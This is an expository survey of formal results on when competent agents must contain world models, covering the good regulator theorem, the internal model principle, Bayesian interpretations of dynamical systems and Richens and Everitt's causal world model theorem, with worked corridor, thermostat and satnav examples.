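# Formal criteria for when learning agents acquire world models or goals

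## Agents, environments and three kinds of claim

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that can operate a web browser. One can ask whether such a system has a model of its environment, meaning information about what its actions lead to, and whether it pursues a goal or only appears to. Attempts to settle such questions with definitions and theorems go back at least to the decision theory of the 1940s. These questions have become more pressing because engineers now train most agents instead of designing them part by part, so they don't write the model in themselves and have to find out whether the agent has one.

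The answer matters for safety. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a delivery drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map. If the map labels a highway as the delivery address, the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. Checking the drone's goal would not reveal this fault, just as checking its map would not reveal that someone had sent it out with a bomb.

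### The corridor

Most of the basic ideas can be illustrated in an environment with five states, here called the corridor. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses it to illustrate a set of definitions. The states are positions in a row, numbered −2 to 2 from left to right. At each step the agent chooses to move left or right. A left move succeeds with probability p_L and a right move with probability p_R. If a move fails, the agent stays where it is. A successful move past either end returns the agent to 0. Let p_L = 0.6 and p_R = 0.8. Four right moves then take the agent from −2 to 2 with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

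The corridor is a *controlled Markov process*, an environment with states, actions and fixed transition probabilities but no reward. A transition probability, written P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state is s′ given the present state s and the action a. "Markov" means that this chance does not depend on earlier states or actions. The corridor has 50 transition probabilities (five states, two actions, five possible next states). Thirty of them are zero and the rest follow from p_L and p_R, so an observer who knows the layout has only those two numbers left to learn.

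A *history* is the record of states and actions so far, for instance "0, right, 1, left, 0". A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, from the history and any goal it has been set. One of Cifuentes's policies moves the agent back towards the middle from any state. Another uses the exits, moving the agent left from −2 and right from 2. Both depend only on the present state. The rest of the history is useful when the agent doesn't initially know the transition probabilities, because past transitions help to identify how the environment works, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. For example, if six out of ten attempts to move left succeed, that is evidence about p_L.

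Suppose the agent's task, called the exit goal, is to reach either end and then be in the middle on the next step. This goal consists of two sub-goals in sequence, so its *goal depth* is 2. An agent that always moves left will eventually reach −2, but it then has only one try at the exit and succeeds with probability 0.6. An agent that always moves right succeeds with probability 0.8, and no policy does better.

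*Regret* is how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. The always-left agent's regret is 0.2. Several theorems instead use the *failure rate* δ, which is regret as a fraction of the best policy's success probability. For the always-left agent, δ is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) applies the same measure to agents that randomise. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose which exit to head for has a success probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.125.

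A *reward* is a number attached to each state and action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards can distinguish between policies that achieve a goal equally well. Both of Cifuentes's policies are certain to reach the middle eventually, but if the agent gets one point for every step spent at 0, arriving sooner earns more. From −2, the left exit takes 1/0.6, or about 1.7, steps on average, while the walk takes 2/0.8 = 2.5.

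So far the agent always sees where it is. Under *partial observability*, its observations do not fully reveal the state. In Cifuentes's version, the position sensor reads FAIL with some fixed probability. Suppose the agent saw that it was at 0, moved right, and now reads FAIL. It is at 1 with probability 0.8 and still at 0 with probability 0.2, but it cannot work that out without a record of the previous step. The agent can also achieve a goal without observing that it has, because the goal concerns its real position and the sensor may fail at that moment.

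In Levine's account, an *intervention* replaces one mechanism in the environment and leaves the others unchanged. For example, weakening the motor that drives right moves could lower p_R to 0.3 while p_L stays at 0.6. An agent that kept using the right-hand exit would then have a failure rate of 0.5. To keep its regret low across many such changes, an agent would have to switch exits when p_R falls below p_L.

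### What "world model" means

The term "world model" has several quite different meanings. In the corridor example, it can mean a next-state predictor, which takes a position and an action and returns probabilities for the next position. It can also mean a representation inside the agent of the present state, which here is the agent's position. Or it can mean a learned simulator that produces, say, realistic video of the corridor, possibly without taking actions as input.

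The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and recommends separating "predictive world models", which forecast the consequences of actions, from "generative world simulators", which produce realistic sensory data. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look and a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) by whether it improves performance, so progress in one sense may not be comparable with progress in the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would reserve the term for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model transitions and generate testable predictions. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions.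 This definition is reasonable for an introduction, but it doesn't specify how accurate the representation must be, so little can be proved from it.

For theorems, the main choice is between two narrower definitions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the present state and leave the effects of actions to later work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, require an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities in which every entry is accurate to within a stated error. If the permitted error is 0.05, an estimate of 0.57 for p_L is close enough, but 0.5 is not. From here on, "world model" has this second sense unless otherwise stated. Under this definition, an agent that tracks its own position perfectly but carries no information about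 p_L or p_R has no world model, though it could well have one by Li and colleagues' criteria.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose the agent takes the right-hand exit whenever someone gives it the exit goal. An observer who concludes that the agent "has a model of the corridor" could mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is an *as-if attribution*, in which the agent behaves as if it believed right moves were more reliable. Decision theory offers strong results of this kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Levine restates, shows that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), they match the ranking of the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage's later theorem also recovers a set of beliefs. Neither theorem requires the beliefs to be true or the agent to have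 learned anything. Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit a utility function and a world model even to a policy that picks actions at random. In the corridor, an agent that chooses its moves by coin toss behaves as if it believed p_L and p_R were equal, although they are not.

The claim that a model is *determined by the policy* is about what an outsider can infer. Someone who knows the agent's whole policy, and knows that it meets some standard of competence, can compute facts about the real environment. For example, if the agent is optimal for the exit goal and uses the right-hand exit, then p_R is at least as large as p_L. This only compares the two probabilities, but Richens and colleagues prove that competence at a large enough family of multi-step goals determines every transition probability to within an error bound. They describe the model as "determined by the agent's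 policy alone", but their more formal statement is that the model is *identifiable* given both the policy and the assumptions, meaning that together these fix it uniquely up to the stated error. Without the assumption of competence, the agent's going right is compatible with any values of p_L and p_R.

A model is *internally represented* when states inside the agent carry it and affect what the agent does. Evidence for this has to come from examining those states. Li and colleagues require that a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the relevant fact from a neural network's internal activity, and that no equally simple function can recover it directly from the input. The corridor shows why the second condition is needed. When the sensor always works, the input already contains the position, so finding the position inside the network reveals nothing about what the network computes.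 If the position is still there on steps when the sensor reads FAIL, the network has been keeping track of it.

A lookup table shows that these claims are distinct. An engineer who knows both probabilities could work out the best action for every goal and every history and write the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in this table behaves exactly like one that plans with the correct probabilities, so every as-if description of the planner fits it equally well. Its policy also determines just as much about the corridor, because the outsider's inference uses only the policy and the assumption of competence, which are the same in both cases.

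For the exit goal, the table itself has five rows, all containing "right", and no part of it represents 0.8. When the motor weakens, changing one stored number adjusts all the planner's choices, whereas the engineer has to rewrite the table entry by entry. The information is arguably still in the table, spread across the rows for many different goals. Whether this counts as representation depends on how much structure one requires, and people disagree about that. Li and colleagues would not apply the word "model" even to a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, but make no claim about how the agent uses it.

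Altair (2024), in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem*, observes that any policy that performs well could have a table version, which makes the table a counterexample to inferences from behaviour to structure. Tables can get large. The corridor has just over a million (4¹⁰) possible ten-step histories from a given starting point, and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post written during a fellowship that Altair ran, notes that even an efficiently compressed table grows with its number of entries. Size is a reason to doubt that a trained network is a table, but it does not rule out the possibility.

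An agent can also have an accurate model that its choices don't reveal. For example, an agent might store 0.6 and 0.8 exactly but pick the worse exit because its planner is faulty. The model affects what the agent does, but an outsider who assumed the agent was competent would wrongly conclude from its choices that p_L was the larger number. Richens and colleagues concede that their method can miss knowledge of this kind, which examining the network's internals might find.

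Claims about goals divide in the same way, except that a policy alone does not determine a goal. Richens and colleagues arrange environment, goal and policy in a triangle in which any two can help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, their own theorem derives a model from a policy and its goals, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. For example, an agent that always moves right may be pursuing the exit goal with correct beliefs about the motors, or it may have the goal of visiting position 2, in which case it does not need to know the relative size of p_L and p_R.

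### The form of a selection theorem

Most theorems that connect competence with models share a form that Wentworth (2021) named and described in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem is a result about which "type signatures" of agent a broad class of environments will select for. A type signature describes what parts an agent has and what passes between them. The general form is that for every environment in class E, every agent that meets standard C has property Q.

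Nayebi explains that older results in control theory show only that an optimal agent *can* work from a world model or from probabilities over hidden states. They leave open whether an agent with neither could do as well, a possibility that a selection theorem has to rule out.

Wentworth allows the theorem to address only one narrow aspect of the agent. He also allows it to leave out selection, since a general property of the best-performing agents is enough. Leaving out selection makes theorems easier to find, but a proof that every agent meeting the standard has property Q leaves open whether training will produce an agent that meets the standard.

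A simple selection theorem holds for the corridor. Let E be the set of corridors in which p_L and p_R differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1, let C be optimality for the exit goal, and let Q be the property that the agent heads for the exit with the higher probability. What we learn from the theorem changes if we change E, C or Q.

The class of environments, E, has to be varied enough that no fixed rule succeeds in all of them. If E contained only one corridor, "always go right" might be optimal even for an agent with no information. Altair gives the example of a class containing only mazes without loops, where following the left-hand wall always leads out.

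The standard of performance includes the tasks as well as the pass mark. If the goal is "reach the middle eventually" instead of the exit goal, both of Cifuentes's policies are optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't learn anything about the probabilities from a policy's optimality. Nayebi states the general rule that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. Lowering the pass mark weakens the conclusion more gradually. If an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.25 always uses the right-hand exit, we can conclude only that p_R is at least three quarters of p_L.

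The conclusion may be about what the policy determines or about what is inside the agent, and the second is much harder to establish. Altair wants to conclude that an agent contains a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. He proposes a measure of "agent structure" that runs from zero for a lookup table to one for an ideal agent, and that should rise as the required performance rises and the permitted program length falls. He offers this as a loose formalism and says it is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the objects in it, including the measure of structure, are still undefined.

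## Early theorems that a good controller must model what it controls

The best-known early theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show that controlling a complicated system requires modeling it. They also hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain helps its owner survive by regulating the owner's surroundings. They proved a much weaker claim than the one in their title, and later authors have tried to prove results closer to it.

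### The good regulator theorem

The setup has three variables: the system's state S, which varies at random with fixed probabilities; the regulator's action R; and the outcome Z, which depends only on S and R. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives the example of a thermostat, where S is the outdoor temperature, R is the heating or cooling, and Z is the room temperature. The regulator sees S, so its policy is P(R | S), the probability of each action given the state.

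By Conant and Ashby's standard, a regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. The standard doesn't specify which outcome the regulator should produce, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would score well, as Harwood notes.

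Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome a and sometimes one that leads to outcome b. If a is at least as likely as b overall, the regulator could always take the first action in that state, which would move probability from b to a. Making the two probabilities more unequal in this way always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Harwood's worked example has three equally likely states. The regulator produces outcome z₁ in two of them and tosses a coin between z₁ and z₃ in the other. Outcome z₁ then has probability 5/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead produces z₁ in all three states, the entropy falls to zero.

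An optimal regulator may choose at random among actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and remove the randomness by picking one action for each state. This leaves a function from states to actions, R = h(S), which is what they mean when they call the regulator a model of the system.

But h can be a constant function. If one action gives the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always takes it is both optimal and simple. Harwood points out that it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model of S. The corridor agent that moves right from every position has a constant policy like this. A regulator that copies its input also qualifies, however complicated the system is. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022), a blog post on the paper, calls the main result "correct but trivial", which seems fair.

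An outsider can learn a little from such a policy. Suppose that in state 1 the regulator can bring about either a or b, while state 2 always leads to a and state 3 always leads to b. The best choice in state 1 is whichever outcome the other two states make more likely, so if the regulator chooses a, the outsider can infer that state 2 is at least as common as state 3. As with the choice of exit in the corridor, the outsider learns how two probabilities compare, but not their values.

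### Storing information before the task is known

A regulator rarely sees the whole state. In an example from *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025), the state is a string of ten bits and the regulator sees only the first five. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) allows for this by giving the regulator data X that bears on the state S. It also replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility. Once the regulator has seen a reading x, only the *posterior* distribution over states, P(S | X = x), matters for its choice. Two readings with the same posterior pose the same problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It behaves just like a machine that computes the posterior and decides from that alone.

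Wentworth was unsure whether this result held for entropy. A regulator can maximise expected utility separately for each reading, but entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the best response to one reading can depend on the responses to others (as in the three-state example above). Harwood proved that the result does hold for entropy, even when the outcome is partly random.

His argument holds fixed what the regulator does on every reading except x. If the regulator randomises between two actions on x, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two distributions that each action alone would produce. Entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the two actions alone must give lower entropy than the mixture. By the same reasoning, if two readings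 have the same posterior and the regulator answers them with actions that have different effects, it would do better to use one of those actions for both. Harwood stresses that this result constrains what the regulator does but not how it works inside. Even a constant policy can satisfy it.

Wentworth's further repair does constrain what the regulator stores internally. The regulator sees X and stores a summary M before receiving Y, which determines its task. It then chooses its action from M and Y, without seeing X again. Wentworth requires M to hold as little information as optimal play allows. He also requires the tasks to be varied enough that, for any two readings of X that give different posteriors, optimal play differs on at least one task. Under these conditions, M takes the same value for two readings exactly when they give the same posterior.

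To see why, suppose first that two readings have the same posterior. Every task then poses the same problem after either reading, so storing a difference between them would waste memory. If the posteriors differ, some task calls for different play, which is possible only if M differs. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the optimal strategy is unique.)

For example, let S be whether it will rain and X a barometer reading, and suppose that the chance of rain is 60% after one reading and 70% after another. If the regulator only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, carrying one may be best after either reading, so M need not distinguish them. But suppose the regulator might also have to decide whether to pay 65p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. It should buy the ticket after the second reading but not the first, so M must distinguish them. If the ticket could have any price,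 M must distinguish any two readings that give different chances of rain.

The most important assumption is that tasks vary, because this excludes the constant function. If the only task were to stay dry and umbrellas were weightless, the best policy would be always to carry one, and M could be empty. The regulator needs a memory because the data arrive before the task, and it can't simply keep the raw reading because that memory must be minimal. Richens and colleagues use a large family of goals for much the same purpose as Wentworth's tasks.

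S can be anything the regulator is uncertain about, including the corridor's p_L and p_R, so the theorem could in principle apply to a world model as well as to a representation of the present state. But M need only correspond one-to-one with the posteriors. Its values could be arbitrary labels, with a table that gives the right action for each label and task. The theorem also assumes exact optimality and minimal storage, and a trained network may have neither. (Touchette and Lloyd's bound, which a later section covers, relates a controller's information to the entropy it can remove.)

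### The internal model principle

In all of these theorems, the regulator never sees the outcome of its action. One reader of Harwood's 2025 post objected that the theorems don't cover a room thermostat, and that it regulates the temperature without modelling anything. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and corrects the error. Conant and Ashby had called such regulation inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. Engineers usually use this method nonetheless, and Francis and Wonham's internal model principle (1976) applies to it.

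Francis and Wonham studied linear systems, in which rates of change are weighted sums of the variables and inputs. They assumed that the disturbances come from a source with known dynamics but an unknown starting state. The controller has to keep the whole system stable, bring the error to zero whatever the source's starting state, and keep doing so if the system's parameters change slightly. They proved that any controller that meets these requirements must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the source's dynamics within the feedback path.

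The simplest disturbance is a constant one. Suppose a draught cools a room by d degrees an hour, where d is constant but unknown, and the heater warms it by u degrees an hour. Let e be the number of degrees by which the room is below its target, so that

de/dt = d − u.

A proportional controller sets u = ke. The temperature settles when u = d, which leaves an error of d/k. With d = 10 and k = 5, the room stays 2 degrees too cold. Raising k to 10 halves the error, but no finite k removes it.

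An *integrator* solves the problem by adding up the error over time. Let w be a stored quantity that changes at the rate dw/dt = ge, and set u = ke + w. For any positive k and g the system settles, and it can settle only where e = 0, because otherwise w would still be changing. At that point u = w = d, so w equals the strength of the draught, which the controller never measured.

Any linear controller that works from the error alone needs an integrator to cancel a constant draught. Once the error is zero, the controller receives no input, yet its output has to stay at d, whatever d is. Some part of the controller must therefore be able to hold any value while its input is zero, as an integrator does. The draught's rate of change is zero, and so is the integrator's once the error is zero. This shared equation is the "internal model". To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls like a sine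 wave over 24 hours, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period.

Francis and Wonham's conditions rule out some obvious shortcuts. A heater with a preset output of 10 cancels only this draught. A proportional controller that also measured the draught and added d to the heater's output would need no integrator if the heater were perfect. But if the heater delivered 5% less than it should, then with k = 5 an error of about 0.1 degrees would remain, which an integrator would also remove.

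Unlike the good regulator theorem, this result is about the controller's own dynamics, and a constant function cannot satisfy it. However, the model covers only the source of the disturbance, not how the room responds to heat.

Extending the principle beyond linear systems requires further assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines these assumptions and discusses a version of the principle by Hepburn and Wonham. In their version, a controller models its environment if there is a map from the environment's states onto the controller's states such that stepping the environment forward and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then stepping the controller forward. In the heated room, the map takes each d to w = d.

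To prove that such a map exists, Hepburn and Wonham assume that the controller's state stops depending on its input once the system has reached its target. Baltieri and colleagues object that this isn't true of many controllers, such as one that must keep reacting to noise to hold a temperature within a margin. Hepburn and Wonham also assume that, once regulation has succeeded, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. The definition again allows the constant function, so a controller with a single state counts as a model of any environment.

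### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

A different approach asks when an observer can consistently treat a machine's states as beliefs. In Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, a machine is a set of states with a rule for how each input changes the state. To interpret it, the observer supplies a model of how some hidden variable changes and produces the machine's inputs. The observer also supplies a map ψ that gives each machine state y a probability distribution ψ(y) over the hidden variable. The interpretation is consistent if these distributions follow Bayes' rule. When input s takes the machine from y to y′, ψ(y′) must be what Bayes' rule would give someone who started with ψ(y), accepted the model and saw s. (Inputs that have zero probability under ψ(y) are exempt.)

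One of their examples is a machine that stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. Suppose the observer's model is that the coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Each head then doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them, so the observer can consistently interpret a stored value of k as a belief, with odds of 2ᵏ to 1, that the coin favours heads. At k = 2, that is a probability of 0.8. If the observer's model instead has biases of three quarters and one quarter, each head triples the odds and the same state stands for a probability of 0.9, and the machine's dynamics don't favour either interpretation.

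The machine therefore does not uniquely determine the beliefs attributed to it. Those beliefs can also be false, because the definition does not refer to the machine's actual surroundings. Like Savage's theorem, the approach shows only that a system can be described as if it had beliefs, though it starts from internal states instead of choices. Some machines can be consistently interpreted only as having beliefs that never change. If a machine is so noisy that any input can take it from any state to any other, every state must carry the same posterior.

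Baltieri and colleagues connect this approach to the internal model principle. They prove that every model in Hepburn and Wonham's sense yields a consistent interpretation that uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. This interpretation is limited because observations never affect the beliefs.

### A good regulator theorem for embodied agents

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, apply the same idea to regulation. The agent has a state x and the environment a state y. At each step the agent takes an action that depends on x, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent updates x. There is no randomness. An observer chooses a *good set* G of joint states (x, y), which might specify the temperature of a room or of the agent's own body. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set K that agent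 and environment never leave once they are in it.

The observer can then use K to interpret the agent's state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to K. After an action and a sensor reading, a perfect reasoner would keep only the environment states compatible with both. The agent's new belief must include all of these states. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting some information.

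A simple example is a thermostat with two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step the thermostat switches off if the room is at 22 degrees or above, switches on if it is at 20 or below, and otherwise stays the same. The good set is 20 to 22 degrees. The system then cycles through four joint states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. "On" therefore stands for the belief that the room is at 20 or 21, and "off" for the belief that it is at 21 or 22. When the room reaches 22, a perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature, but the thermostat retains only the belief that it is 21 or 22.

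The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has beliefs of this kind that update consistently, are non-empty in at least one state and include only good environment states. The proof mostly restates these conditions in terms of K. Beliefs update consistently if and only if nothing leads out of K, and they include only good states if and only if K lies inside G.

If the good set were 19 to 25 degrees and the observer chose the largest possible K, "on" would stand for any temperature from 19 to 24, although the thermostat would be the same. By this account a thermostat does have a model, contrary to what Harwood's reader claimed, but a very modest one that depends heavily on the observer's choice of K.

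Virgo and colleagues note that even a doorstop has a model. The doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that the environment is somewhere in K, never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. They use trivial models to accommodate apparent counterexamples such as Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that seem to regulate without modelling anything.

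These trivial cases do not contradict the theorem, but they considerably weaken it as a claim about models. Since a doorstop meets the definition of a good regulator, successful regulation never shows by itself that an agent's states carry information about its environment. One would also have to show that the beliefs differ from one state to another, and Virgo and colleagues offer no method for separating the trivial part of an interpretation from the rest. The theorem also does not show that the agent has a world model in the sense used here, because the beliefs concern the environment's present state and the observer supplies the rules by which that state changes. Requiring varied tasks, as Wentworth does, would exclude the doorstop, but the definition of a good regulator does not include this requirement.

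Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that anyone designing a regulator must build a model. Virgo and colleagues do not draw that conclusion from theirs, because a designer can make a doorstop without building a model first.

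## Causal models from agents that adapt to changed environments

A doorstop counts as a good regulator because the definition doesn't require it to cope with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use a much stricter criterion, which requires an agent to perform well after any of a very large range of changes to its environment. A constant policy cannot meet this criterion, because they consider only tasks in which some changes call for a different policy. They prove that such an agent's policies determine a causal model of the environment, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if its regret is small. They present the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

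### Networks, decisions and shifts

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, which has a set of variables, a graph with arrows from causes to their direct effects (and no loops), and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint distribution of all the variables. Forcing X to take the value x, written do(X = x), removes X's probabilities from the product, sets X to x and leaves everything else unchanged. Adding a decision D and a utility U turns the network into a *causal influence diagram*. The agent chooses D after seeing some of the variables, and U is a known function of D and some of the variables.

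For example, suppose a satnav chooses between a motorway and a back road for one driver. Let X be 1 if there are roadworks on the motorway and Y be 1 if there is a traffic jam on it. There are roadworks half the time, and the chance of a jam is 0.8 with roadworks and 0.2 without. The back road takes two minutes longer than a clear motorway, but roadworks add one minute to the motorway journey and a jam adds five. The back road therefore saves 5Y + X − 2 minutes. The satnav does not observe X or Y. On ordinary days the back road saves one minute on average, so an optimal satnav chooses it.

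Richens and Everitt change the environment through *local interventions*, which alter a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables, such as "set it to 0" or "swap 0 and 1". They chose these because local interventions make sense whatever the graph is, whereas making jams depend on roadworks would create a loop if jams already caused roadworks. They also allow *mixtures*, which apply one of several local interventions at random with stated probabilities, and changes that hide some of the agent's inputs.

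An agent, in this setting, is a function that takes a description of the shift and returns a policy. (Later work such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same definition.) Its expected utility must be within δ of the best possible under every shift in the set. Two further conditions apply to the task:

- The decision has no effect on any variable that affects the utility. One driver's route does not cause roadworks or jams, so the satnav meets this condition.
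- No single policy is optimal for every distribution of the variables.

The main theorem is that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions identify the graph and joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. "Almost all" excludes coincidences that have probability zero if one draws the environment's probabilities and utilities from a smooth distribution. For instance, if the weather made journey times more variable without changing their average, the agent's choices would never reveal the weather's effect.

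Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. Someone who has the causal network can work out an optimal policy for any shift, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that copes with enough changes while pursuing one goal therefore carries enough information to pursue many others. (Richens and colleagues later varied the goals instead of the environment.)

### The switching point

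Suppose an outsider knows the formula for the time saved and can tell the satnav about shifts, but doesn't know any of the probabilities or whether roadworks cause jams or jams cause roadworks. The outsider first wants to find p, the chance of a jam when someone cancels all roadworks. Under this shift, the back road saves b = 5p − 2 minutes on average. The true value of p is 0.2, so b is −1 and the satnav chooses the motorway. From this choice, the outsider learns only that b is not positive, so p is at most 0.4.

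To find b exactly, the outsider mixes this shift with one whose effect is already known. If someone cancels the roadworks and also causes a jam, the back road saves exactly three minutes. Let the first shift happen with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The average saving is then

qb + 3(1 − q).

The satnav chooses the back road at q = 0 and the motorway at q = 1. The average saving changes linearly with q, so the satnav switches only once, where the two roads are equally good. By trying different values of q, the outsider finds the switch at q = 0.75. Setting the average saving to zero there gives b = −1, and therefore p = 0.2.

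The outsider can do the same for the other three probabilities:

| Shift of interest | Known shift mixed with it | Switch at q = | Average saving b | Probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No roadworks | Jam only (saves 3) | 0.75 | −1 | Jam: 0.2 |
| Roadworks | Neither (saves −2) | 0.40 | 3 | Jam: 0.8 |
| No jam | Jam only (saves 3) | 0.67 | −1.5 | Roadworks: 0.5 |
| Jam | Neither (saves −2) | 0.36 | 3.5 | Roadworks: 0.5 |

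Imposing roadworks raises the chance of a jam from 0.2 to 0.8, so roadworks cause jams. Jams don't cause roadworks, because imposing a jam leaves the chance of roadworks at 0.5. The outsider has now worked out the whole network by observing only which road the satnav chose.

In larger networks, the procedure works backwards from the utility. Suppose frost damages the motorway and causes roadworks. Once the outsider knows how roadworks affect jams, they can calculate how much roadworks matter to the driver. A switching point under imposed frost then gives the probability of roadworks after frost. The outsider fixes every variable that isn't on the path from frost to the utility, so that only one probability is unknown at a time. To find a variable's direct causes, they change the other variables one by one and see whether its probabilities change. Some variables matter only because the agent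 sees them, such as a radio report that doesn't affect the traffic. For these, the outsider hides the agent's other inputs and uses a similar argument.

### Agents with some regret

Suppose the satnav's choices may lengthen the drive by up to 0.2 minutes on average. In the first row of the table, it can switch roads at any q from 0.70 to 0.80, because the two roads differ by at most 0.2 minutes in that range. The outsider's estimate of p could be anything from 0.14 to 0.25. Halving the permitted regret roughly halves this range. The outsider adds an arrow to the graph only when the possible error is too small to explain the difference between two estimates. The recovered graph can therefore miss weak causes, but it contains no false ones.

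The blog post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* identifies three additional assumptions in this part of the proof. The agent must not randomise, its regret must be small after every observation instead of just on average, and its switching points must be only slightly shifted from the optimal agent's. The regret bound does not rule out randomising. A satnav that took the wrong road 5% of the time would lose at most 0.15 minutes on average in the first row of the table, yet it would have no clean switching point. In this example, the outsider could instead look for the point where the satnav's more frequent choice changes. This doubles the possible error but keeps it proportional to δ.

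Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two options and two binary variables that the agent couldn't see. They chose the joint distribution, the direction of the arrow between the variables and the utility function at random. To simulate imperfect agents, they calculated the optimal decision and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret. This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents, at least in very small networks. Because Richens and Everitt computed the agents' choices from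 the true network, the experiment doesn't test whether training produces agents that meet the bound.

### Why passive data are not enough

Suppose developers train the satnav only on a long record of ordinary days. Roadworks and a jam occur together on 40% of days, neither occurs on 40%, and each occurs alone on 10%. The true network, in which roadworks cause jams, fits this record perfectly, but so does a network with the arrow reversed. In the reversed network, jams occur half the time, and the probability of roadworks is 0.8 with a jam and 0.2 without one. The two networks make identical predictions for any day when nobody interferes.

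The two networks make different predictions once the council cancels all roadworks. Under the true network, the chance of a jam falls to 0.2 and the motorway is a minute faster on average. Under the reversed network, jams are as common as before, so the back road should save half a minute. A satnav that used the reversed network would choose the back road and lose a minute on average. A longer record would not distinguish the networks, because both imply the same distribution of records. Trying both roads on ordinary days wouldn't either, because the choice of road doesn't affect roadworks or jams.

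Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new environments can involve a hidden causal discovery problem. An agent with no data from the changed environment has to infer the direction of causation from data collected in the original one, which is impossible without further assumptions about how the variables are related. But a small amount of the right data can be enough. For example, if the police clear every traffic jam and roadworks remain as common as before, then jams don't cause roadworks.

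An earlier result, the causal hierarchy theorem, shows that passive data almost always leave some causal relations undetermined. This left open whether an agent needs a causal model to act well, since choosing good actions might require knowing far less. Richens and Everitt show that to act well under a wide enough range of shifts, an agent must know all the causal relations that bear on the utility. An agent whose training data don't determine the causal model can meet the regret bound only by luck or with the help of other assumptions.

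### How much the theorem asks of the agent

The satnav receives a description of each shift, though it has no sensor to detect one. Real agents usually have to work out what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier, so any knowledge necessary for the easier task is also necessary for the harder one. The description can't make the task harder, because an agent that doesn't need it can ignore it.

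This reply is sound, but it leaves open when the agent acquired the knowledge. Suppose the satnav relearned the best road by trial and error after every shift. The outsider could use exactly the same procedure to recover the network, even if the satnav had known nothing about roadworks or jams beforehand. The claim that an agent "must have learned a causal model" is therefore convincing only for agents that adapt without new data, which is the case that most interests Richens and Everitt. (Agents that infer the shift from experience come up in a later section; *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes that they maintain a joint belief about the state and the environment they are in.)

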